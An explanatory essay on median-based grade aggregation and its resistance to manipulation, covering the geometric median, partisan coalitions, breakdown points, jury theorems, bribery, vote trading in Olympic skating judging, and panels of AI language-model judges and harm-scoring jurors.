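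With one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With more, it can avoid some odd results of taking a separate median for each criterion. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people who each want to give the whole budget to a different project. The separate medians are all zero, but the geometric median gives each project a third. The geometric median always lies within the region spanned by the graders' points, so if every proposal adds up to the budget, the result does too. However, the criteria need comparable scales. If technique is graded from 0 to 100 and artistry from 0 to 10, technique will largely determine the distances between graders' points.

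Suppose each grader pulls the result towards his own point with the same force. The geometric median is where the pulls balance. Moving his point directly away from the result doesn't change the direction of a grader's pull, so he gains nothing by it, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) note in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions*. But he can gain by moving his point in a way that changes the direction.

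Suppose three graders give technique and artistry (0, 5), (10, 5) and (0, 4), and a fourth wants the result to be (5, 6). Whether he writes (5, 6) or exaggerates to (10, 6), the four grades are the corners of a four-sided figure. Their geometric median is where the diagonals cross, because that point lies on the straight line between each pair of opposite corners. If he writes (5, 6), the result is (2.5, 5), which is about 2.7 from his ideal. If he writes (10, 6), the result is (5, 5), which is only 1 away. Exaggerating his technique grade gets him the result he wanted on technique, the criterion on which his colleagues disagree most.

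His gain can be measured as the ratio of the two distances. If the third grader gives artistry 4.9 instead of 4, and the fourth wants 5.1 instead of 6, writing 10 for technique cuts his distance from 2.5 to 0.1, a factor of 25. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no fixed limit on this ratio holds for every panel. But the ratio can make manipulation look more serious than it is, because the misreport moves the technique grade by 2.5 points in both versions of the example.

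They also prove a more reassuring result for large panels. If there are at least five criteria and the graders' points come independently from a smooth distribution, the factor is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on how unevenly opinions are spread. To calculate it, they measure how sharply the graders' average distance from a point rises as that point moves away from the geometric median in different directions. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. The limit is then between

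$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda = 1$, a grader in a very large panel gains almost nothing by misreporting. If $\Lambda = 4$, the limit on his gain is a factor somewhere between 1.25 and 4. The curvature is smallest along the criteria on which graders are most divided, so polarisation weakens the guarantee.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which graders exaggerate on the most divisive criterion, making the panel look more divided and giving others more reason to exaggerate too. They suggest stretching the scales before calculating the geometric median, so that graders have less influence on divisive criteria. But they leave open how to find the right amount of stretching, or whether one always exists.

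Separate medians are the better choice if honest reporting is the main concern. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that, for two criteria, separate medians are also the best strategy-proof rule for keeping the total distance to the graders' points small in the worst case. The case for the geometric median is stronger when the graders have no stake in the result but sometimes make bizarre mistakes.

### AI judges with corrupted scores

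Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, tested the geometric median on such graders. They used 13 AI language models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, to score answers written by other models. From these they formed four panels of three judges and compared the mean, separate medians and the geometric median on three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 answers that people had scored from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as correctness and coherence;
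- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities;
- HelpSteer 3, where the target is a single number showing which of two answers people preferred and by how much.

They then replaced some of the judges' scores with bad ones. Each judge's scores for each answer had the same chance of being corrupted, which they varied from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of ten. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

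| Type of corruption | What a corrupted judge returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 for every quality | Mean and geometric median within about 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | The correct scores turned upside down | Mean and geometric median within about 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score for each quality, at random | Geometric median better than both other rules |
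| Far off the scale | The correct scores plus 10, plus wild random errors | Both medians far better than the mean |

The geometric median was most useful against random extremes. On HelpSteer 2, with 30 per cent corruption, one three-member panel had an error of 1.18 under the geometric median and about 1.45 under the mean. The largest single judge, Mistral-Large-3, had an error of 1.55 at the same rate, although it has 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel combined.

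A median limits the effect of a bad score whether or not anyone detects it. Acharya and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that separate medians miss this kind of corruption because each score looks plausible by itself. With one corrupted judge out of three, the median for each quality is still one of the two sound judges' scores, but it is always the one nearer to the corrupted score, so the bad judge shifts every quality a little. The geometric median usually stays closer to the midpoint between the two sound judges.

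The largest errors come from scores far off the scale. At 40 per cent corruption on HelpSteer 2, one panel's error was about 4,951 under the mean and 9.2 under the geometric median. Neither result is usable, because even the worst possible set of scores on the scale, with five qualities each scored from 0 to 4, is only 8.9 away from the correct set in straight-line distance. The geometric median failed because at this corruption rate two or more of the three judges are corrupted 35 per cent of the time. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have helped far more than changing how the scores were combined.

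The same objection applies to their proof that the mean has "unbounded" bias. If judge $i$ fails with probability $\alpha_i$ and returns $\mu_i$ on average when he does, and the correct score is $y$, the mean's bias on one quality is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i(\mu_i - y).$$

The bias can grow without limit only if $\mu_i$ can lie arbitrarily far outside the scale. On a scale of length $L$, the bias is at most $L$ times the average failure rate. For scores from 0 to 4 and a failure rate of 30 per cent, that is at most 1.2 points, which is still serious.

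The mean did slightly better than the geometric median in two of the tests. With no added corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1 per cent larger than the mean's, and at most 6.4 per cent larger. The mean also did slightly better when the replacement scores were the correct ones plus moderate random noise, because averaging cancels errors that are equally likely to go either way.

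For zeros and inverted scores, where the rules were close, Acharya and colleagues suggest that the errors cancel out under the mean. This can't explain the zeros, which always pull the score down. A likelier reason is that a median of three is right when one judge fails but completely wrong when two do. Suppose sound judges always give the correct score and corrupted ones all give the same wrong score, at a distance $s$ from it. If each judge fails independently with probability $r$, the mean-square errors are

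$$\text{mean: } s^2\left(r^2 + \frac{r(1-r)}{3}\right), \qquad \text{either median: } s^2\,(3r^2 - 2r^3).$$

The medians do better when failures are rare ($r$ below one sixth), and the mean does better above that. Failures are often that rare in practice. The 13 judges returned unreadable answers 0.6 per cent of the time on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4 per cent on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest model did so 33 per cent of the time on HelpSteer 3. An organiser can also detect an unreadable answer and discard it instead of counting it as a zero.

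The experiment may still flatter the medians, because it corrupted each judge independently. Real judges tend to go wrong on the same answers. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's scores fell within a chosen distance of the reference scores, and calculated how strongly these successes and failures were correlated between judges. On HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, the average correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the benchmark and the distance. By their formula, three judges with a correlation of $\gamma$ are worth only

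$$\frac{3}{1+2\gamma}$$

independent ones, which is about 1.5 here. Even a very large panel would be worth only about two.

If each of three judges fails on 10 per cent of answers and their failures are independent, two or more of them will fail on the same answer 2.8 per cent of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, any given pair fails together on 5.5 per cent of answers, so a majority of the panel fails at least that often. These correlations describe ordinary inaccuracy, and complete breakdowns may be more or less strongly correlated.

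## When several graders push the same way

If five graders on a panel of nine want the final grade to be a 10, the median gives them a 10. The median is still group strategy-proof, meaning that no group of graders can all get a result they prefer by misreporting together. The five graders don't need to misreport, because they get the 10 by reporting the grade they want.

### What a group cannot do

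A rule that protects against single graders doesn't always protect against groups. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, look for conditions under which protection against individuals guarantees protection against groups. Peleg and Sudhölter note that the median of an odd panel protects against both when graders have single-peaked preferences over one final grade.

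To prove it, suppose a panel of $2k+1$ graders would give a final grade of $m$ if everyone reported their ideal grade, but a group misreports and raises the result above $m$.

- Before the misreport, at least $k+1$ grades were at or below $m$.
- Afterwards, at most $k$ are, because the new median is higher than $m$.
- So at least one member of the group has an ideal at or below $m$ but wrote a grade above it.

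That member prefers the old result to the new one, so he has no reason to take part unless someone pays him. The same argument, with the directions reversed, covers groups that lower the result. The proof also works with phantom grades.

Balinski and Laraki illustrate this with Honda's marks at the 2001 Four Continents championships. His median was 10.8, and four of the nine judges had given him more. If all four had raised their marks to 12.0, his median would still have been 10.8, but his mean would have risen from 10.72 to 11.17. The four judges who had given him less than 10.8 could not have lowered his median either.

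Groups have more power when they care about a ranking. The median stops a single grader from both raising his favourite and lowering its rival. Balinski and Laraki write that this partial guarantee also covers groups acting together, but it does so only if the group's members are all harsh graders or all generous ones. In this example, the first two graders both prefer A.

| | Harsh grader | Generous grader | Other three | Median |
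|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 1, 4, 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |

If the harsh grader gives A a 10, A's median rises to 6, still below B's 7. If the generous grader gives B a 0, B's median falls to 5, still above A's 4. Neither grader alone can make A win, but if both do this, A wins by 6 to 5.

### Partisans who tell the truth

Group strategy-proofness compares the result of a joint misreport with the result a group would get by reporting the final grades its members want. Partisans who want a 10 already do that when they write 10s, so this guarantees only that they can't do better by writing something else.

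To find how far they move the result, suppose a panel has $n = 2k+1$ seats and $c$ of the graders are partisans who write 10, with $c \le k$. The others are honest, meaning that they write the grade they think the item deserves. In order, their grades are $y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_{n-c}$. The partisans' grades all go at the top of the list, so the honest grades keep their places at the bottom, and the median is the $(k+1)$th lowest honest grade:

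$$\text{final grade} = y_{k+1}.$$

Suppose five honest graders on a panel of nine give 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four partisans each give 10. The final grade is the median of all nine, 8, which is the highest honest grade. The median of the honest grades alone is 6. If a fifth partisan replaces one of the honest graders, the final grade is 10.

Each pair of partisans pushing the same way moves the result one place along the list of honest grades. The table starts with the same five honest graders and adds partisans two at a time.

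| Partisans added | Size of panel | Median | Mean | Linear median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7.14 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 7.78 | 6.67 |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | 8.18 | 7.00 |

With four partisans, the median is already slightly worse than the mean. Trimming does not solve this, because two partisans are enough to defeat a rule that drops one grade at each end. The linear median does best here, but it can do worse than the plain median on poor work. If the five honest grades are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, four partisans raise the plain median to 3 and the linear median to 4.44. Under the linear median, four 10s among nine grades guarantee a result of at least four ninths of the scale, however bad the item is.

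Partisans who push in opposite directions cancel out under the median. If two of the four partisans write 0 instead of 10, the nine grades are 0, 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 10, and the median is 6, the same as for the five honest grades alone. The mean falls from 6 to 5.56 when the partisans are included, because a 0 is further from the honest grades than a 10 is. In general, if $u$ partisans write 10 and $d$ write 0, and neither group is a majority, the final grade is $y_{k+1-d}$, which is $(u-d)/2$ places above the middle of the honest grades.

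A group that can choose its grades freely and push in either direction can put the result anywhere from $y_{k+1-c}$ to $y_{k+1}$. This interval is the gap within which a single grader can move the result when $c=1$, and the whole range of the honest grades when $c=k$.

The group also doesn't have to write 10s. If the four partisans all write 8, the nine grades are 4, 5, 6, 7 and five 8s, and the final grade is still 8. An organiser looking for suspicious grades would probably pick out the honest 4. If she discarded every grade more than two points from the median, she would remove the 4 and the 5 and keep all the partisans. Loh (2025) also warns, in *Short course on robust statistics*, that when data are cleaned before analysis, several outliers may "mask" one another, so that the cleaning procedure rejects none of them.

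### Large panels

Adding graders makes a single partisan less powerful, but it doesn't help if the number of partisans grows in proportion. Suppose a share $e$ of a large panel writes 10, with $e$ below one half. Honest graders make up $1-e$ of the panel, and the final grade is the point with half of the whole panel below it. If a share $q$ of the honest graders is below that point, then

$$(1-e)\,q = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{2(1-e)}.$$

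This formula doesn't depend on the size of the panel. The next table applies it to two panels that grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest grades on the first panel follow a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of one point, while those on the second are spread evenly over the scale.

| Share of partisans | Percentile of honest grades that becomes the median | Bell curve: median | Bell curve: mean | Even spread: median | Even spread: mean |
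|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 7.00 | 7.0 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 7.14 | 7.3 | 5.56 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 7.32 | 7.6 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 71.4 | 7.57 | 7.9 | 7.14 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 7.97 | 8.2 | 8.33 | 7.0 |

If the honest graders roughly agree, the median does better than the mean, and its advantage is much larger when the partisans write 0. When 40 per cent of the first panel write 0, the median falls to 6.03 and the mean to 4.2. If honest grades are spread evenly, the median does worse than the mean whatever the share of partisans.

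A panel divided into two camps of similar size is again the worst case. Suppose 55 per cent of honest graders write 3 and 45 per cent write 8. The honest median is 3, but the panel's median becomes 8 once $q$ exceeds 0.55, which happens when partisans make up just over one in eleven of the panel. The same partisans would raise the mean by less than half a point.

A larger panel does help in another way if the organiser draws graders at random from a pool that includes some partisans. If 40 per cent of the pool are partisans who all push the same way, they will have a majority on 27 per cent of nine-member panels but only about 2 per cent of 101-member panels. The larger panel will usually avoid a partisan majority, but its result will still typically be at about the 83rd percentile of honest opinion.

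### The breakdown point

Statisticians often sum up a rule's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad grades that can push the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971, with finite-sample versions following in the early 1980s. On a panel of nine, one bad grade can ruin the mean, but it takes five to ruin the median. Loh instead uses the largest share that cannot ruin the result, which is 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median. By either definition, the median's breakdown point approaches one half as the panel grows.

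No rule can do better if it is translation-invariant, which means that adding a point to every grade adds a point to the result. Suppose half the graders write 0 and half write a large number, $M$. If the rule could withstand half the grades being bad, its result would have to stay within some fixed distance of 0, in case the first half are honest, and within the same distance of $M$, in case the second half are. This is impossible when $M$ is large enough. *Least Median of Squares Regression*, which is about fitting lines to data, gives a similar reason for calling 50 per cent the best that can be expected.

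The breakdown point suits Galton's juries, whose members could name any sum of money, better than it suits a competition. On a scale from 0 to 10, no grade can push the result arbitrarily far, so the natural equivalent is the share of bad grades needed to push it to the end of the scale. For the median that share is still about half, but the mean reaches 10 only if every grader writes 10. By this definition, the mean has the higher breakdown point, even though a single grader can shift it more easily.

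The breakdown point also does not measure distortion short of breakdown. Loh's notes include the statistician Peter Huber's comparison of the breakdown point to the size of disturbance a bridge can take before it breaks down. A bridge can sag a long way before it fails, and similarly, four partisans on a panel of nine can move the median to the highest honest grade without breaking it.

For a small share of partisans, the sag is roughly

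$$\frac{e}{2 f(m)},$$

where $f(m)$ is the density of honest grades at the median. For the bell curve in the table, 10 per cent of partisans should therefore move the median by 0.125 points, and the exact figure is 0.140. A rule of thumb in Loh's notes says that straight-line estimates like this tend to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point, which here means 12.5 per cent of partisans, and usable up to half of it. At 40 per cent, the estimate is 0.50 points but the true shift is 0.97.

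### Huber's result on bias

Huber asked in 1964 how large the error can be when most of the data are good but a share $e$ can be anything at all. In the setting that Loh describes, the good data come from a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and bias is the distance between the result and the centre of that distribution when the sample is very large. The median's bias is worst when all the bad data lie far out on the same side, as a coalition's grades do. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the worst bias is

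$$b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-e)}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its centre. This is the shift in the table, 0.32 points for 20 per cent of partisans.

Huber proved that no translation-invariant rule has a smaller worst-case bias. The idea is that two different situations can produce exactly the same grades. With $e = 0.2$, it is possible to construct a set of grades, symmetric around 7, that fits either of these descriptions:

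- honest grades are centred on 6.68, and 20 per cent of the panel are pushing up;
- honest grades are centred on 7.32, and 20 per cent are pushing down.

A rule's only input is the grades, so it must return the same number in both cases. That number will be wrong by at least 0.32 in one of them. The median returns 7, which is wrong by 0.32 in each.

Huber's result is a good reason to use the median when honest graders mostly agree and the organiser doesn't know which way the partisans lean. It doesn't cover panels that divide into two camps, because their honest grades have two peaks. It also doesn't compare the median with the linear median, which isn't translation-invariant because its phantoms stay in place when every grader adds a point.

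### Two bad jurors out of five

The protection offered by a breakdown point of one half is easy to overstate. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five AI language models as jurors to score answers to medical questions, which one of the five had also written. Each juror scored 2,849 answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy. For each answer, the study took the jurors' median score on each kind of harm, and it rated the answer "Critical" if any of the seven medians was 0.4 or more.

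Ministral-14B wrote the answers and also graded them, and it was one of the two graders whose score was most often the median.

In their "Median Robustness" proposition, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa state that if at most two jurors are adversarial or unreliable, "the aggregated score equals the median of the remaining three reliable jurors", so two bad jurors cannot corrupt the verdict.

Two bad jurors out of five can move the median enough to change the verdict. Suppose the three reliable jurors give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the two bad jurors both give 1.0. The median of the reliable scores is 0.2, but the median of all five is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.4. Two bad jurors can also hide a harmful answer. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 and the bad jurors both give 0, the median falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

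The proposition relies on the fact that the highest and lowest of five scores don't affect the median if the middle three stay fixed. But two bad jurors take those two places only if they err in opposite directions. When both give 1.0, they take the top two places and push a reliable score out of the middle three.

With at most two bad jurors out of five, the result stays between the lowest and highest reliable scores. This helps when the reliable jurors agree, because if all three score below 0.4, two bad jurors can't get the answer flagged for that kind of harm. If the reliable scores fall on both sides of 0.4, the bad jurors decide the verdict. If they both score high, a single reliable score of 0.4 or more is enough for a Critical verdict, and if they both score low, all three reliable scores must reach 0.4.

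Disagreement is likely on this jury. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for informational harm, which triggered most of the Critical verdicts, averaged 0.40 times the jury's mean, while Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm averaged 2.08 times the mean. Because there are seven kinds of harm, two jurors who always score high need only one reliable juror to give a score of at least 0.4 on any one of them.

Two jurors could fail in the same direction without hostile intent. If the program that combined the scores could not read a juror's output after several attempts, it would have recorded that juror's score as 0 for every kind of harm. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report that this never happened in their runs. If it had happened to two jurors at once, the result would have been the lowest of the other three scores.

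### Errors that graders share

The coalition formula applies whether or not the graders coordinate. Four graders who overrate a performance because they all missed the same fault move the median as far as four conspirators who give those same grades. Unlike a coalition, a shared error can affect the whole panel. AI judges are an obvious case, because Acharya and colleagues found that their errors are strongly correlated.

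The hope that honest errors will cancel out rests on jury theorems, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 18th-century work on majority votes. Dietrich and List prove one for medians. They call a grader competent if he is more likely than not to avoid grading too high, and also more likely than not to avoid grading too low. If all the graders are competent to the same degree and grade independently, the probability that the median is exactly right rises as the panel grows and approaches 1.

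The median is too high only if more than half the graders are too high. Suppose each grader independently has a 30 per cent chance of being too high, a 30 per cent chance of being too low and a 40 per cent chance of being right. The median of nine such graders is too high about 10 per cent of the time and too low equally often, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, even though each grader is right only 40 per cent of the time.

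Dietrich and List show that graders need only be competent on average, not equally good, for the probability that the group is right to approach certainty as the group grows. In a talk for the *Computational Social Choice Seminar*, Morreau (2018) presented a jury theorem for grades that depends on how errors are distributed across the whole group. For example, if 45 per cent of a large panel always grade too low, 45 per cent always grade too high and 10 per cent are right, the median is right.

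The assumption that graders err independently is harder to do without. Graders talk to one another, rely on the same evidence and work under the same conditions, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose one item in five is misleading, perhaps because the graders can't see a fault from where they sit. On these items, each grader has a 70 per cent chance of grading too high, a 10 per cent chance of grading too low and a 20 per cent chance of being right. The table shows how often the median is right.

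| Graders | No misleading items | One item in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 9 | 80% | 66% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

In the second column of results, adding graders raises accuracy at first but can never take it much above 80 per cent, because a large panel almost always gets the misleading items wrong. Dietrich and List prove a weaker theorem for cases like this one. If favourable conditions are at least as likely as equally unfavourable ones, a larger panel is still more reliable than a smaller one, but its chance of being right no longer approaches certainty.

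*Jury Theorems*, a review of this literature, describes a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Graders' errors may look independent once the organiser accounts for everything that influenced them all, such as the hidden fault. But the graders are no longer competent on items with a hidden fault. The review therefore attributes the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises.

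Some correlation is harmless. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. If judges trained at the same school share its blind spots, an organiser can reduce the average covariance by adding judges from other schools, but not by adding more from the same school.

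### Correcting a known bias

If the organiser knows which way her graders tend to err, she can choose a different order function. Suppose a share $u$ of a large panel grades too low and a share $v$ grades too high. The grade with a share $p$ of the panel's grades at or below it is right whenever

$$u < p < 1 - v.$$

Some value of $p$ satisfies this as long as $u + v$ is less than 1, which only requires that some graders are right. *A skewed jury theorem* (Kilinc, 2025) uses quantiles such as the median or the first quartile to develop a jury theorem of this kind that doesn't require individual graders to be competent.

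Suppose each grader independently has a 60 per cent chance of being too high, a 10 per cent chance of being too low and a 30 per cent chance of being right. The median of nine grades is then right 27 per cent of the time, while the third lowest grade is right 72 per cent of the time and is just as strategy-proof.

The same method works against partisans if the organiser knows how many there are and which way they push. With two partisans writing 10 on a panel of nine, the fourth lowest grade is the median of the seven honest ones. On a large panel where a share $e$ of the graders are such partisans, the organiser should take the grade with a share $(1-e)/2$ of the panel below it. If 20 per cent are partisans, this is the 40th percentile.

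No choice of order function helps if every grader is one point too generous, because nobody has given the right grade. The organiser could instead subtract a point from the result.

These corrections depend on good evidence about the bias, perhaps from past items whose true quality later became clear. If each of nine graders has a 30 per cent chance of grading too high and the same chance of grading too low, the third lowest grade is right only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the median. Three partisans writing 0 can also bring the third lowest grade down to 0, whereas five would be needed to do the same to the median.

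## Bribes, vote trading and rewards for agreement

When a group of graders moves a median by misreporting, at least one of them ends up with a final grade he likes less. He may still take part if he gets something in return, such as money, a colleague's help with another item, or a bonus the organiser pays graders who agree with the panel.

### The price of a median

Suppose an outsider wants a panel of $2k+1$ graders to give an item at least $T$. The median reaches $T$ as soon as $k+1$ of the grades do. If $g$ graders would write $T$ or more anyway, and $g$ is at most $k$, he has to bribe

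$$k+1-g$$

of the others. He can ignore everyone who is already on his side, and $k$ of those who aren't.

If the honest grades are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, an outsider who wants a median of 8 has to bribe two graders. If they are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, a single bribe raises the median from 5 to 8. The outsider would probably approach the grader who gave the 5, since an 8 would look least odd coming from that grader, but bribing either of the two who gave lower grades would also work. Raising the mean of the same five grades from 5.4 to 8 would take 13 extra points, more than any one grader can add.

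### When one grader pays another

The briber may also sit on the panel. In *Manipulation through Bribes*, Schummer (2000) calls a rule bribe-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting alone, and nobody can pay a colleague to misreport and leave both better off.

The median of an odd panel is bribe-proof in the special case where every grader loses €100 for each point between the final grade and his ideal. Only a grader whose ideal is at or below the median can raise it, and he loses €100 for each point he raises it. No single colleague gains more than €100 per point, so none can compensate him and still profit.

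Schummer points out that small changes to these preferences make bribery worthwhile. In each case, the middle grader can set the median anywhere from 3 to 9, and a colleague wants a 9.

- The middle grader wants a 7 but loses only €20 per point, while his colleague loses €100 per point. If the colleague pays him €100 to write 9, he is €60 better off and the colleague €100.
- Both lose €100 per point, but final grades must be whole numbers and the middle grader's ideal is 6.4. A 6 costs him €40 and a 7 costs him €60, so any payment above €20 persuades him to write 7. The colleague gains €100 from the change.
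- Both lose €100 times the square of the distance, and the middle grader wants a 7. Raising the result to 8 costs him €100 and saves his colleague €300.

Even the special case fails if two graders can share the cost of a bribe, which Schummer's definition doesn't allow. If five graders have ideal grades of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 9, and each loses €100 for every point between the final grade and their ideal, the two who want a 9 can each pay €120 to the grader in the middle to write 9 instead of 7. This raises the median to 9. He loses €200 but receives €240, and the other two each gain €200 for their €120, so all three profit.

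Changing the rule would do little to prevent bribery. Schummer proves that if there are finitely many possible results and preferences can vary continuously, no grader's report can make another grader better or worse off under a bribe-proof rule. If preferences can also vary widely enough, the only bribe-proof rules are those that always return the same result. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2015), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, found one of the few useful exceptions, but it covers a narrow class of preferences. Bribery is therefore no reason to prefer the mean to the median.

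A would-be briber's main difficulty is trust. Schummer assumes that the briber pays, that the grader keeps his side of the deal, and that each knows what the other wants. Without that knowledge, a grader who was going to give a 9 anyway can pretend to want a 7 and take a bribe for the 9.

### Trading grades on two items

Graders can bribe one another without money if they grade more than one item. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo grade two items. Ana cares most about item 1 and Ben about item 2.

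| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, honest grades | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Item 2, honest grades | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Item 1, after a trade | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Item 2, after a trade | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

Ana gets the 9 she wanted for item 1, but item 2 also gets a 9 when she wanted a 5. She gains overall if she cares more about each point on item 1 than on item 2. Ben gains in the same way. Cleo, who wanted a 3 for both, ends up four points further from her ideal on each item.

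Each median is still group strategy-proof by itself. With only one item to grade, Ana would not have agreed to raise item 2, and Ben would not have agreed to raise item 1. The guarantee fails for the two items together because Ana and Ben can compensate each other.

The trade has a weakness. Suppose Ana and Ben each count double any point on their favourite item. The table shows how many weighted points each loses, depending on whether they keep the bargain or grade honestly.

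| | Ben keeps the bargain | Ben writes his honest grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the bargain | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 12, Ben 0 |
| Ana writes her honest grades | Ana 0, Ben 12 | Ana 8, Ben 8 |

Ana does better by breaking her promise whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a single trade between strangers who can't see each other's grades would probably collapse. Judges who meet several times a season and can see each other's grades are in a much better position to trade.

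### The 2002 Olympic pairs event

At the Salt Lake City Olympics in February 2002, Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze of Russia beat Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada in the pairs figure skating by five judges to four. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, voted for the Russians. She then said that the head of the French skating federation, Didier Gailhaguet, had pressed her to do so, allegedly in return for help for the French couple in the ice dance a few days later. Le Gougne afterwards withdrew this account, and Gailhaguet denied it. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second set of gold medals, and the ISU suspended Le Gougne and Gailhaguet for three years.

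In *National bias in international sports judging*, a review of 68 studies and articles, Braeunig (2025) notes that analyses of the scores have found no direct evidence of misconduct by Le Gougne. This isn't surprising, because the two pairs were closely matched and four of the other eight judges made the same choice, so her vote did not stand out. Since those eight were split evenly, anyone who wanted to decide the event needed only one more vote.

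### National bias in the scores

Scores from many competitions may show a pattern that a single vote does not. The economist Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared judges' scores for their compatriots with other judges' scores for the same performances. He found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping favoured athletes from their own countries. He also examined how the other judges scored athletes who had a compatriot on the panel.

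*How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares how the other judges in two sports marked an athlete who had a compatriot on the panel. In ski jumping, the other four judges marked the athlete down slightly, which cancelled out the compatriot's favouritism. In figure skating, the other judges marked the athlete up, and most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel came from their marks. Skaters also did better when a compatriot was judging a different event.

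Zitzewitz takes this as evidence of vote trading. Generous marks from the rest of a panel could have other explanations. Braeunig describes a similar pattern in dressage, where judges may be reluctant to give outlying scores or may come to feel like a team. But neither explanation accounts for the benefit of having a compatriot on another panel, which the alleged bargain of 2002 would have produced. The ski jumping result is less certain, because two later studies suggest that judges' reactions to one another's bias shrink once the analysis accounts for spectators and home advantage.

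Zitzewitz also inferred from the skating scores which countries' judges tended to support each other. Braeunig reports that these blocs closely matched the two sides in the 2002 dispute, but that other researchers criticised the lack of rigorous statistical testing. A separate study of skating from 1948 to 2002 found bias between NATO and Warsaw Pact countries that decreased after the Cold War. Shared taste may explain part of this, since one study found that East and West German judges' scores were positively correlated.

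Favouritism towards compatriots is much better established than vote trading. Of the 34 studies in Braeunig's review that looked for it, 28 found at least some indication of it. The twelve with the best controls, including for each judge's general leniency, all found it in at least one of the sports they covered. Those sports included gymnastics, diving, dressage, skating and ski jumping. The bias was typically between 13 and 50 per cent of the standard deviation of judges' scores for the same performance, but it can be larger for particular countries. In ski jumping, where that standard deviation is 0.3 points, Science Norway reports a bias of 0.22 points for one country. Judges seem less inclined to mark down their compatriots' rivals. Only one well-controlled study found that they did, in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, and the effect was 5 to 7 per cent of the standard deviation.

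The problem also occurs outside sport. Krumer and colleagues cite evidence that grant applicants are more likely to succeed when a panel member shares their affiliation, and that geographical and cultural ties influence voting in the Eurovision Song Contest.

Middlemost rules do little against a bias of half a standard deviation. Suppose one judge out of nine adds that much to a compatriot's score. This raises the mean by 0.056 standard deviations. The median usually doesn't move, but about one time in nine the biased judge's score is the median and the bias counts almost in full. The average effect on the median is therefore about 0.054 standard deviations, practically the same as the effect on the mean.

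Zitzewitz suggests that dropping extreme scores may even have encouraged vote trading in figure skating, although Braeunig cautions that the causality is unclear. The median, which drops every score but one, illustrates the incentive. Suppose a grader wants a 10 for an item and his four colleagues give it 6, 7, 7 and 8. Under the median, he can't raise the result above 7 alone, but it rises to 8 if he persuades one of the colleagues who gave a 7 to write 10 too. Under the mean, he can raise the result alone, and an ally only doubles the effect.

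### Paying graders to agree

An organiser who can't check which answer is right may pay graders for being close to the median. Buterin (2014) proposed this in *SchellingCoin* for Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly runs programs able to hold and pay out money. These programs can't look up the dollar price of a currency, so people have to report it.

In Buterin's scheme, users first submit a scrambled version of their answer and reveal the answer in the next step, which stops them from copying one another. The program sorts the answers and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The Ethereum Foundation's *Advanced Contract Programming Example SchellingCoin* (2014) describes a version with deposits, in which anyone outside the middle half pays a small penalty and the median becomes the official price.

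The scheme relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Buterin's example is two prisoners who will go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100,000, the only round number on the list. He argues that the truth is usually the most obvious Schelling point.

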